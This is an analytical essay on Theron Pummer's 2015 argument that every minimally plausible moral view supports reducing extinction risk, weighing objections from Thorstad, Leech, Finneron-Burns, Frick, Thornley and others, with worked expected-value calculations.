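# Theron Pummer's "Moral Agreement on Saving the World"

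## What Pummer wrote and what it claims

*Moral Agreement on Saving the World* (2015) is a short essay by the philosopher Theron Pummer. He argues that people of every minimally plausible moral outlook should agree that it is very important to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, that eliminates all intelligent beings on Earth. The essay appeared on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog where academics write about moral questions for a general readership.

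Pummer thinks agreement is already reasonable on one practical question, without trying to settle how deep the disagreements in moral philosophy go. He writes that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists "should all agree that we should try to save the world". He argues that these views, as well as egoism and views that see no good in creating happy people, can give us strong reasons to reduce the risk. The *convergence claim* is the thesis that all minimally plausible moral views support trying to save the world.

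### Publication

Pummer posted the essay in 2015, most likely in May. The post is undated, but in the list of *Theron Pummer's Posts* it comes directly before "Adding Happy People", which the index of Practical Ethics lists under June 2015. Its serial number on the blog, 11237, is also slightly lower than the 11251 of a May 2015 guest post about that month's British general election, Miller, Bernstein and colleagues' *An Open Response to Roache's Anti-Conservatism*.

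Pummer was then a Junior Research Fellow at St Anne's College, Oxford, and his author page, *Theron Pummer*, lists his interests as well-being, the relevance of numbers in ethics and the moral significance of persons. Several of his other posts from the period are about charity and population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. He is now a professor of philosophy at the University of St Andrews and, according to the university's entry for his paper *Lopsided Lives* (2017), directs its Centre for Ethics, Philosophy and Public Affairs. He returned to existential risk in *Review of The Precipice* (2020), his review of the philosopher Toby Ord's book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

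The essay seems to have been published only as a blog post. David Edmonds's anthology *Philosophers Take On the World* (2016) collects short pieces from the blog, and its contents list includes Pummer's "Adding Happy People" but not this essay. None of the thirteen essays in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), Peter Singer's collection on Derek Parfit, is by Pummer. According to Andrew Sepielli's review, that collection is about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true.

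### The moral views Pummer addresses

According to *consequentialism*, we should bring about the outcome that is impartially best, meaning that nobody's well-being counts for more because of who they are. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being.

*Deontology* is the family of views on which what is right depends on duties, rights and constraints, not only on outcomes. Most deontologists hold that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though five survivors would be a better outcome than one.

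*Virtue ethicists* judge an act by whether an honest, just or generous person would do it, and treat good character as more basic than rules or results.

*Egoism* is the view that each agent should maximise their own good. What this means in practice depends heavily on what is good for a person. An egoist who counts only pleasure will give different advice from one who also counts friendship and a meaningful life.

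The philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between *promoting* and *honouring* a value helps explain why one might expect these views to disagree about extinction. To promote a value is to bring about more of it, while to honour it is to live by it in one's own conduct. Someone who honours honesty does not lie, whereas someone who promotes it might tell one lie to prevent ten. The pseudonymous writer technicalities, in *Existential Risk as Common Cause* (2018), associates consequentialism with promoting, and deontology and virtue ethics with honouring. Preventing a catastrophe looks like a clear case of promoting, so a consequentialist argument for it is easy to make. Pummer's essay is interesting mainly because he thinks deontologists and virtue ethicists are also bound to prevent one.

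### The form and strength of the claim

Near the end of the essay Pummer says what sort of agreement he has in mind. Let *E* stand for certain empirical assumptions about what future lives would most likely be like. The convergence claim is then:

> If *E* is true, every minimally plausible moral view implies that reducing extinction risk is very important.

The thesis covers every minimally plausible view, so it would be false if even one such view implied that extinction doesn't matter, or is welcome, when *E* holds. Much therefore depends on which views count as minimally plausible, a term Pummer explains through examples and does not define. He excludes any view that implies that I have little or no reason to help other people whenever I don't care about them. For this reason he dismisses hedonistic egoism, on which each person should maximise their own pleasure, and the view that nobody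 has a reason to do anything they do not actually desire to do.

If a view could fail the test just because it gave no weight to extinction, the convergence claim would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. Pummer mostly avoids this problem. He objects to hedonistic egoism because of how it would have us treat the poor, and a person could accept that objection without ever having thought about extinction. But a loose standard can still strongly affect the verdict in a borderline case, and he gives no rule for deciding such cases.

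The convergence claim is only that the moral views would agree *if* certain facts about future lives were as Pummer supposes. Pummer says he is optimistic about the future, but the claim could be true even if his optimism is mistaken. A pessimist who expects our descendants to be miserable can therefore accept the claim while rejecting the advice to save the world, because she denies *E*. The essay opens with the advice and reaches the conditional only later, which makes the two easy to confuse. To get from the conditional to the advice, Pummer needs a separate argument that *E* is true.

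The phrase "very important" still needs explaining, and in places the essay uses stronger language. Pummer writes that reducing the risk is "easily the most important thing in the whole world", provided that the well-being of possible future people matters as much as that of people now alive and that future people would have good lives. For deontology and virtue ethics, he writes of "very strong reasons" to reduce the risk, at least when doing so does not significantly involve harming others or damaging one's own character. A strong reason in this sense weighs heavily in favour of an act but can still be outweighed. A deontologist might have a very strong reason to prevent a nuclear war and yet be forbidden to murder an innocent person to prevent it.

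As technicalities remarks, the end of the world is unsurprisingly bad from a great many points of view, since almost anything a person values would be lost with it. technicalities finds the thought interesting only if it gets us from "good" to "the most important thing to do". Pummer's claim falls between the two. "Very important" is strong enough to rule out the view that extinction would be a minor misfortune, but it does not settle where a donor with a fixed sum of money should send it.

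### Pummer's reply to his readers

Several commenters read the post as a claim about priorities. One asked whether to stop giving to the Against Malaria Foundation and donate to NASA instead. Another agreed that the risks deserved some attention but put them second to the immediate needs of the living. A third worried about cases where making the future safer would leave people alive today worse off.

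Pummer answered them together in a comment under *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*. His claim was that minimally plausible views, including those that give *no* moral significance to the well-being of possible future people, agree that reducing extinction risk is "merely" very important. He deliberately left open how it compares with other things we could be doing. He had not set out to defend the idea that possible future people matter equally, or that reducing extinction risk is the most important thing to work on, although he considers both defensible. He conceded that his claim is somewhat vague, but thought it worth making anyway.

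This narrows the dispute considerably. Someone who would rather fund malaria nets than asteroid defence can accept the convergence claim, as long as they still think extinction risk is very important. But that claim alone is not enough to answer the reader who asked about NASA.

In a more searching comment, one reader asked which risks Pummer had in mind when he wrote "save the world", and what would count as escaping them. The reader asked whether it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear gradually by evolving into another species, or to end abruptly if that spared people agonising pain from a gene they all carried. Without answers, the commenter argued, Pummer's conclusion was either a trivial consequence of one contestable picture of morality or a restatement of what any moral theory is for.

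Pummer replied that he meant a catastrophe that would quickly "wipe out all sentient life on Earth", such as a sufficiently bad nuclear war or the impact of a large enough asteroid. He is concerned with sentient life, meaning beings that can have experiences and so fare well or badly, rather than with humanity as such. He is especially concerned with intelligent life, at least because of what it can bring about and possibly because it matters more in itself. Gradual evolution into a new species would therefore not be a catastrophe in his sense, since sentient and intelligent beings would still exist. He did not address the painful gene.

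The reply also changes the disaster from one that eliminates all *intelligent* beings, as in the essay, to one that wipes out all *sentient* life. A disease that killed every human being but spared the other animals would fit the essay's description, at least if no other animal counts as intelligent in the relevant sense, but not the reply's. Pummer gives intelligent life a special place, so he presumably wants to include such a disease, and the essay's wording is the better guide to his thesis.

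His term for these dangers, "existential risk", can also mislead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Stefan Riedener quotes in *Existential Risks from a Thomist Christian Perspective* (2021), uses it both for the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and for the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential, which could include a world that survived for ever under a brutal tyranny. Pummer's essay is only about extinction, so "extinction risk" is the more exact term.

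Some readers doubted that life is, on the whole, worth living, and were not persuaded by the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose work Pummer had cited. Pummer conceded that citing Pinker was not enough, that the question is a difficult empirical one, and that the well-being of wild animals complicates it further. He had a hunch that the distant future was more likely to go extraordinarily well than proportionately badly, and asked readers for evidence either way. These admissions weaken the case for *E*, and so the case for acting, but they do not affect the conditional claim.

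### Parfit and agreement in ethics

Pummer closes the essay with a passage from chapter 36 of *On What Matters*, in which Derek Parfit (1942–2017) argued that there are objective moral truths. Parfit writes that we live "during the hinge of history". He says that science and technology are changing the world faster than ever, and that if humanity acts wisely over the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous period. Our descendants could then spread through the galaxy and might make the further future very good. The passage ends with a moral judgement: "If our selfish recklessness ends human history, we would be acting very wrongly."

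Pummer introduces Parfit as a philosopher who emphasised both future generations and agreement in ethics. In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that the best versions of three traditions, which most philosophers regard as rivals, support the same principles. The first is rule consequentialism, which favours the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. The second derives from Immanuel Kant and favours principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. The third is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which favours principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

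Parfit had a particular reason to want this result. If careful thinkers can discover moral truths, then lasting disagreement among them is a worry, because it suggests that some or all of them have no reliable way of finding those truths. He took the threat seriously enough to try to play down his differences with Friedrich Nietzsche over suffering and inequality. Andrew Huddleston contests that attempt in Singer's volume, and Sepielli thinks Huddleston makes Nietzsche a more formidable opponent than Parfit would have liked.

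Parfit sought agreement on the principles that explain what makes an act wrong, whereas Pummer needs agreement only on one practical conclusion. People who disagree about lying, punishment and promises, and about why anything is wrong at all, can still agree on that conclusion. So the convergence claim could be true even if Parfit's three traditions never agree on principles.

Riedener's argument is an example of this limited agreement. Starting from the theology of Thomas Aquinas, he concludes, as many consequentialists do, that reducing the risk of extinction is extremely important, but for different reasons, which don't involve adding up the happiness of future people. On his reading of Aquinas, humanity as a whole has a duty to continue the species, so driving ourselves extinct would be a complete and irreversible failure to fulfil our natural purpose. It would also be a grave form of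 pride, because we would have overestimated our mastery of our own technology and so made a decision about life and death that belongs to God.

The overlap is still narrower than it may look. Riedener limits his argument to extinction that humans cause themselves, before any non-human intelligence has taken their place, whereas Pummer's examples include an asteroid. For a consequentialist, the cause of the disaster makes no difference to how bad it would be. But a charge of pride does not obviously apply to an asteroid strike, so a Thomist would need another reason to want to prevent one.

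## The argument from future people, and why it is meant to bind non-consequentialists

For a consequentialist, well-being is one of the things that make an outcome good, and impartiality means that a future person's well-being counts as much as a living person's. In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, Pummer puts the number of people who could exist in the future at "trillions upon trillions… upon trillions". A catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would also prevent all of those lives. If those lives would have been good, the loss is far greater than the deaths alone.

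Pummer thinks the argument survives even if future people count for very little. Reducing extinction risk would arguably still be the most important thing in the world, he writes, if their well-being had only 0.001% as much weight as that of existing people. He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *P* be the number of people alive, *F* the number who will live later if we avoid extinction, and *w* the weight of a future person relative to a living one. If all these lives are equally good, the future matters more than the present when

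> *wF* > *P*, or equivalently *F* > *P*/*w*.

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so with a weight of 0.001%, or 0.00001, *P*/*w* is 820 trillion. If the future would hold more lives than that, it outweighs the present even at Pummer's tiny weight. A trillion trillion future people would be more than a billion times this threshold. If anything, the threshold is too high, because extinction would deprive a living person of only the rest of a life but would prevent a future person's whole life.

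Still, 820 trillion is a lot of people. At ten billion new people per century, humanity would need 8.2 million years to reach that total, or less if it spread to other planets.

The calculation compares how much of the value of avoiding extinction concerns living people with how much concerns future people. To compare reducing extinction risk with fighting malaria or poverty, a donor would also need to know how much her money would lower the probability of extinction and how much good it would do elsewhere.

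That probability may be minute, which raises a problem Pummer discussed five years later in his review of Toby Ord's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose that preserving humanity's long-term potential is billions of times better than saving 100 people. Anyone who maximises expected value should then prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving that potential to saving the 100 people for certain. Many of us would be reluctant to make that choice. But Pummer points out that the conclusion does not depend on maximising expected value, and that we can avoid it only by giving up some other principle that looks innocuous.

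### The effect of continuing risk

The number of people who *could* exist is not the number we should expect, because humanity might survive this century and die out in the next. The philosopher David Thorstad works out how much this matters in *High risk, low reward*. He begins with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, the probability of extinction in each century is always *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

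> *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks as they were. Our chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. If we do get through, we gain this century's value plus the expected value of all the later ones, which comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore

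> *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out because, when *r* is high, a given fractional cut removes more percentage points of risk but protects a shorter future, and these effects balance exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, which is half a century of human life. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth no more than *v*. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20%, and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

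The model also raises a problem for the 0.001% figure. With ten billion new people per century and a constant risk of 0.1% per century, we should expect about ten trillion future people. At Pummer's weight, they count for as much as 100 million living people, a little over 1% of those alive. For future people to count for as much as everyone alive, we would have to expect 820 trillion of them, which requires a risk of about 1 in 82,000 per century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. So at this weight, future people count for as much as everyone alive only if we expect far larger populations, or far greater safety, than we have now.

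Larger future populations strengthen the argument much less when the risk per century is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950*v* when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5*v* when it is 20%. Lasting safety measures don't make up for high risk either. At 20% risk, a 10% cut in every future century's risk is worth about 0.56*v* if value does not grow.

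Thorstad argues against the thesis that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, but he allows that it may still be quite valuable. A tenth of *v*, the value of a hundred years of life for all of humanity, is a great deal. But a project that removed only a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of *v*, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. The model is therefore compatible with Pummer's claim that reducing existential risk is "very important", but it blocks the inference from trillions of possible people to "easily the most important thing in the whole world".

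### Whether the risk will fall

The payoff is enormous only if humanity has a good chance of reaching a time when the risk is very low and stays low. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the dangerous period before then the "time of perils". The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is 20% per century until that period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
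|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, we almost certainly won't survive it, and it hardly matters how safe the world would have been afterwards.

The passage from Parfit that closes Pummer's essay assumes that the dangerous period will last only a few centuries. Pummer calls this description accurate but does not argue for it. The empirical condition he states is about how good future lives would be. To show that the benefit is astronomical, he would also need to assume that the risk will fall.

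Thorstad considers three reasons to think it will. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad finds this short on detail, and doubts that any one improvement would be large enough. Political unity, for example, would make decision-makers care about everyone, not only their own citizens. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would multiply their stake in survival by less than seven. Even for a country with 5%, the stake would grow only twentyfold, and Thorstad thinks the argument needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

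Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that risk should first rise and then fall. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad rates this among the best arguments available. Thorstad's main objection is that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who think the risk is high worry about new technology. He adds that countries tend to underinvest in safety because much of the benefit goes to others.

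The last suggestion is to settle other planets. This would protect us well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these natural risks make up a very small part of the one in six total risk that Ord estimates for the next hundred years. A few colonists on Mars would protect us much less against an engineered pandemic.

These are good reasons not to assume that the risk will fall steeply, but they do not show that it won't. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence might end the danger. A defender of Pummer doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall steeply. Even a 10% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then drop to 0.01% would alone add about 16*v* to the expected value of a 10% cut. But the defender can't infer a huge payoff directly from the number of people who might exist.

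### From consequentialism to other views

Pummer thinks the argument so far, which is about how good or bad outcomes are, should matter to non-consequentialists too. He expects some readers to think that it matters only to consequentialists, and he calls this "a huge mistake". Non-consequentialists deny that outcomes are all that matters, but they need not think that outcomes are irrelevant. Pummer quotes John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism: "All ethical doctrines worth our attention take consequences into account in judging rightness." Rawls added that a doctrine that ignored them would be "irrational, crazy".

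Pummer concludes that any minimally plausible deontology or virtue ethics must be partly concerned with promoting the good from an impartial point of view. Rawls's remark does not fully support this conclusion. I can take consequences into account by asking what my act would do to each person it affects, without adding those effects into an impartial total. And someone who cares about the total may deny that her reason to act keeps growing with every extra trillion people.

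Pummer's proviso that reducing the risk should not significantly involve harming others or damaging one's own character makes the argument easier for non-consequentialists to accept. Paying astronomers to look for asteroids harms nobody, so a deontologist can approve of it without weakening anyone's rights. She can still refuse to test a dangerous vaccine on prisoners against their will, even to prevent a pandemic. Pummer is asking her to agree that we have strong reason to prevent a disaster when we can do so within these limits. That is hard to deny when the disaster would kill 8.2 billion people, but it is less obvious that she must also count the people who would never exist.

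Gavin Leech, who wrote *Existential Risk as Common Cause* under the name technicalities, doubts even the more modest claim. Leech says that deontologists and virtue ethicists honour values rather than promote them, so preventing extinction has no moral force for them unless it is a duty or a virtue, or fits easily under one. Pummer says such views must include some promotion, but Leech does not see how they could without becoming disguised rule utilitarianism.

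In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), Philip Pettit, who drew the distinction, describes honouring a value as following a pattern in one's own conduct. He uses pacifism to illustrate the contrast. The Quakers refused to take part in violence, while Bertrand Russell wanted there to be less of it. Both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed over the Second.

The distinction does not support Leech's conclusion. One of the patterns we can follow is helping people, which means making things go better for them. A deontologist who won't kill one patient to save five can still think that she should treat five patients rather than one when she can't treat them all. This does not make her a rule utilitarian, who would justify the ban on killing by the results of people accepting it. She may think that the patient simply has a right not to be killed. Leech in fact mentions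 generosity and care for others as virtues that could apply to extinction, and they seem to apply quite naturally.

The objection still has some force. A duty to help others may leave me free to choose whom I help, and it may be owed only to people who exist or will exist. A duty with these limits can still apply to a nuclear war, but both limits make it harder to appeal to the trillions of future people.

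Pettit also has an argument that seems to push non-consequentialists towards promotion. If I think it right for anyone in my position to keep a promise, I have a reason to prefer that others keep theirs, and so perhaps a reason to break mine if that would lead many more people to keep theirs. Pettit thinks non-consequentialists can avoid this conclusion only by making rightness relative to the agent, which he sees as a substantial drawback. Even if Pettit's argument works, it is little help to Pummer. Nobody breaks a promise in an empty world, so wanting everyone to keep their promises is no reason to want there to be people.

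### Frick and Finneron-Burns

Johann Frick offers a reason to want people to exist that does not depend on how many there are. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts the view that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives with the view that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful to someone. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, similarly distinguishes those who want more flourishing lives from those who want to conserve something valuable that already exists. Frick thinks that humanity is valuable because of capacities such as language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to make art, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity.

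Frick's reason differs from the consequentialist's in a case where the total number of happy people is fixed. Suppose that trillions of them could either all live at once, after which humanity would die out, or live spread out over a very long period. If all that matters is how many happy lives there are, the long history is no better than the short one. Frick can say that the long history is better, because cherishing or protecting something involves wanting it to last but doesn't require wanting more of it.

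Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a political philosopher, thinks this moves too quickly from the value of individual humans to the value of humanity. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that if individual humans have final value, we could fully respect that value and still let the species end by having no children. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones.

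The comparison seems to me to help Frick as much as it hurts him. Someone who values a forest has a reason to plant trees in it, and someone who values humanity as a whole has a similar reason to want new people. But neither reason requires making the forest or humanity as large as possible. Frick can agree with Pummer that extinction, whether painless or violent, would be a great loss, but he can't use the trillions of possible future people to show how great. And because he wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, his reason would not obviously apply to a future in which everyone's life was wretched.

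Finneron-Burns reaches a narrower conclusion from Scanlon's contractualism, under which a person can reasonably reject a principle only for their own reasons, not for the sum of many people's reasons or because the world would be impersonally better. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people suffering or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can appeal only to the last two.

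She excludes the unborn because nobody bears the burden of not being created. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person never exists, so we owe no one a justification.

Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, mainly because of all the future lives it would prevent. For Finneron-Burns, the additional complaints against the second war come from the last 1%, about 82 million people. She regards both wars as terrible wrongs, so she can agree with Pummer that it is very important to prevent a nuclear war that would kill us all, but she does not agree that the absence of future people is a further wrong. If everyone freely and happily decided to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, her two remaining reasons would not apply.

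Contractualists can resist the exclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on a late paper in which Parfit argued that existence can be good *for* a person without being *better* for them than never existing. If we create a person with a good life, that person has benefited, and their reason to be glad of their life could be a ground for rejecting a principle that would have prevented it. Beard and Kaczmarek add that we would presumably wrong a person by creating them with a life of agony, so an effect can matter even if it consists in someone's coming into existence.

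Finneron-Burns worries that this would give everyone who might have existed a complaint against almost everything we do. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a contractualist can give the benefit of existence less weight than benefits to people who will exist anyway. I think this answers her worry well, but it makes it harder to appeal to the trillions of people who might exist, because a contractualist still has to explain how such small claims could add up when each person can object only on their own behalf. Beard and Kaczmarek do not think they have refuted her, and they regard her position as one of several that a contractualist may legitimately hold.

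### Pummer's asteroid

Pummer raised a further difficulty for deontologists in his 2020 review. The *doctrine of doing and allowing* holds that causing harm is morally worse than merely allowing it. Suppose that an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth unless we deflect it. If we do, life will go on as usual, and over the generations many people will have lives worth living, but many others will have lives so bad that it would have been better for them never to have existed. Deflecting the asteroid would make us, in a way, causally responsible for those bad lives. If we let it strike, we would not be responsible for the resulting deaths in the same way.

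A defender of the doctrine might therefore argue that deflecting the asteroid is wrong, even if the good effects outweigh the bad, or that it is permissible but the moral conflict makes it much less important than it first seemed. Pummer mentions both possibilities in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews without endorsing either.

The stronger conclusion is hard to accept. A surgeon who saves a child's life may make thousands of descendants possible, and some of them will probably be miserable. We don't think she has wronged those descendants, partly because their lives will depend so much on other people's choices and on luck. It would be odd to judge the people who deflect the asteroid more harshly just because they saved more lives.

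The weaker conclusion is a bigger problem for the 2015 essay. Pummer's proviso about harming others seemed to restrict the *means* we may use to save the world, and deflecting an asteroid with an unmanned spacecraft seems a completely innocent means. If the doctrine applies here, the harm comes from the rescue itself, and gentler means would not remove it. A deontologist could accept this without holding the procreation asymmetry, the view that bad lives count against creating people but good lives do not count in favour. She can grant that the good lives are good and outweigh the bad ones, and still think that her reason to deflect the asteroid is weaker than a consequentialist's.

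## Reasons for those who discount future people

The argument from future people works only if they matter at least a little. Pummer thinks that someone who gives them no weight still has strong reasons to prevent extinction. In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, he tries to find such reasons for people with person-affecting views, for egoists, and for anyone unsure which moral view is correct.

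### Existing people and very long lives

On a *person-affecting view*, moral reasons depend on effects on particular people. In Pummer's version, creating happy people does no good in itself, but killing existing people is no less bad. A catastrophe that killed everyone would therefore be terrible. How much we should do to prevent it depends on the size of the risk and on what else we could do.

Pummer compares some cases in *How Important Is Population Ethics?*, an earlier post on the same blog. Suppose we can either save 100 million people from malaria or avert a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With seven billion people alive, the war amounts to 700 million expected deaths, so a person-affecting view favours averting it. If the threat is instead a 1% chance of an equally deadly bioterrorist attack, the expected deaths fall to 70 million, and the person-affecting view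 favours fighting malaria. The switch happens at a risk of one in 70, or about 1.4%. The total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, favours averting the attack even at 1%.

Donors can't lower the risk of extinction by a whole percentage point, so a realistic comparison needs an estimate of what smaller reductions cost. Gregory Lewis made an early estimate in 2018. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk by a hundredth. Each year's spending then lowers the probability of extinction by about one in a million. With 7.6 billion people alive, that saves 7,600 lives on average, at roughly $130,000 each.

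Gavin Leech, writing as technicalities, suggested that people with person-affecting views "probably have to act too" if the risk over the next 80 years is as high as about 1%. One of his readers replied that saving a life by preventing extinction costs $100,000 on Lewis's model, while the Against Malaria Foundation could save one for $3,500. The gap widens if we count years of life instead of lives. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average living person, whereas a child saved from malaria might live another 70. At the reader's prices, a year of life costs $2,500 through extinction prevention and $50 through malaria prevention.

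These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. Another commenter cited an estimate of between $3 and $1,000 per life for work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Lewis's cost estimate would also fall to a tenth if the risk were ten times higher and the same money still cut it by a hundredth. Even at $2,500 per year of life, preventing extinction is cheap compared with health care in rich countries. This is enough to support Pummer's claim that preventing extinction is "merely" very important, but it gives a donor with a person-affecting view little reason to stop buying bed nets.

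Pummer adds that many existing people have a good chance of living very long and very good lives with the help of life-extension technology. He takes the point from Bostrom, who thinks that without it a person-affecting utilitarian should regard extinction risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable to poverty or disease. But we can't be sure, Bostrom argues, that the technology won't arrive in time for some people now alive, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the probability below about 1%. If it would give each of us *N* extra years, the average loss from extinction becomes

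> 40 + 0.01*N* years.

An extra thousand years would raise the loss only from 40 years to 50, but an extra million would raise it to 10,040. Bostrom has in mind perhaps billions of years of experience, with greatly expanded mental powers. He has to assume that the additional years would remain valuable, which he admits is not obvious. Extra centuries might do little for someone who has already had many, just as extra money does little for someone who is already rich. He replies that longer life and greater mental powers need not lose their value in the same way.

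Adding life extension strengthens the case for reducing existential risk over fighting malaria much less than it seems to. A child saved from malaria may also live to benefit from the new technology, and is more likely to do so than the average adult. If life extension makes every life saved 250 times more valuable, that includes the lives saved by bed nets, so fighting malaria is still the better option in Pummer's 1% case. Life extension does strengthen the case against charities that improve lives without prolonging them. It also gives existing people a reason to want the technology soon, even if that means accepting some loss of safety.

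Some person-affecting views count everyone who will exist regardless of what we choose, not only people alive now. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, describes how there could be a vast number of such people. Our influence cannot travel faster than light, so distant aliens may be born before anything we do can affect who they are. If their lives are long, our descendants might reach and help them. A person might also divide into two people, each continuous with the original, perhaps by having their mind copied onto computers. If both count as people who already exist, the number of existing people could grow without limit. These possibilities are too speculative to add much to the ordinary reason not to let eight billion people die.

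That reason depends on death being bad for the person who dies. Epicureans deny this, as one commenter on Leech's essay pointed out. An Epicurean with a person-affecting view could object to the fear and pain of a nuclear war, but would have no similar objection to a catastrophe that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Most people find this view hard to believe, though it has a long history and doesn't require indifference to other people's suffering.

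Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a less extreme position, on which extinction makes things neither better nor worse, other things equal, and the important thing is to do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Someone who holds this position can agree with Pummer about nuclear war, because other things are not equal in a nuclear war.

### Thornley's case against person-affecting views

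Elliott Thornley would instead defend the conclusion by arguing that person-affecting views are mistaken. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to reduce nuclear risks, raising humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival means 10¹⁷ future lives of 70 years each, the nuclear donation adds ten lives, or 700 years, on average. People with person-affecting views can reply that nearly all of these years belong to people who need never exist.

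Thornley's main argument against this reply adapts a case from Parfit. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body, which produces two people, Lefty and Righty, who share her memories and character. If the surgeons leave Anna alone, her life will contain 80 units of well-being. If they divide her, she will have 70 units before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 afterwards.

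If Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives us no reason to create them, many person-affecting views imply that we should not divide Anna, since 80 is more than 70. But Anna is related to both of them in every way that seems to matter in survival, so dividing her looks much better *for Anna*.

Suppose instead that they are not extra people. Then the usual person-affecting views, which add up the well-being of everyone who isn't extra, can require us to divide people with wonderful lives into a huge number of people with lives barely worth living. The total view has a very similar consequence, which many people find repugnant and are drawn to person-affecting views to avoid.

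A compromise would give Lefty and Righty half weight each. Thornley replies with a case in which Anna would have 80 units without the operation. With it, she would have 10 beforehand, and Lefty and Righty would have 60 each afterwards. At half weight that comes to 70, so the compromise favours not operating. But 10 units followed by 90 as Lefty alone would be better for Anna than 80. Adding Righty, with 10, doesn't seem to make things worse for her, and replacing 90 and 10 with 60 each seems to make things better.

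Defenders of the person-affecting view can blame the adding up instead, and they may distrust intuitions about operations that nobody can perform. Thornley also reports a simpler objection that bears directly on extinction. Suppose everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person scratches her finger. If well-being is all that matters, some person-affecting views forbid her to scratch it.

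These arguments would help Pummer only by changing people's minds about future people, whereas he hopes to show that people should already agree with him. As Thornley acknowledges, the arguments also don't settle where the $4,500 should go, because there are other ways to resist the argument for the nuclear donation.

### Egoism and the ring of invisibility

An egoist also has a reason not to want a catastrophe, because it would kill her. Pummer suggests that if she cares only about her own pleasure, she might fund life-extension research or arrange to have her body frozen when she dies. She might also give money to reduce extinction risk, so that there is a world for her to live in. He is not sure how strong her reasons would be.

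On Lewis's assumptions, an egoist's reasons to help pay for preventing extinction would be extremely weak. If $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, then $1,000 lowers it by one in a trillion. An egoist with 40 years left who gave $1,000 would gain about a thousandth of a second of life on average. She therefore has almost no reason to pay for prevention herself, even though she has a strong reason to want somebody to prevent the catastrophe.

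Pummer replies that hedonistic egoism is not minimally plausible. He adapts Plato's story about a ring that makes its wearer invisible. While wearing it, Ayn could get some pleasure from helping the poor, or slightly more from severely harming them. According to hedonistic egoism, she should harm them. To avoid this implication, Pummer says, egoists must count meaningfulness as part of well-being and hold that a life's meaningfulness depends significantly on concern for others. An egoist with this view of well-being would have strong reasons to prevent extinction.

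The ring example supports a smaller change to egoism than this. An egoist could say that cruelty is bad for the person who commits it, so Ayn would ruin her own life by harming the poor. That handles the ring example, but it doesn't give Ayn a stake in humanity's survival.

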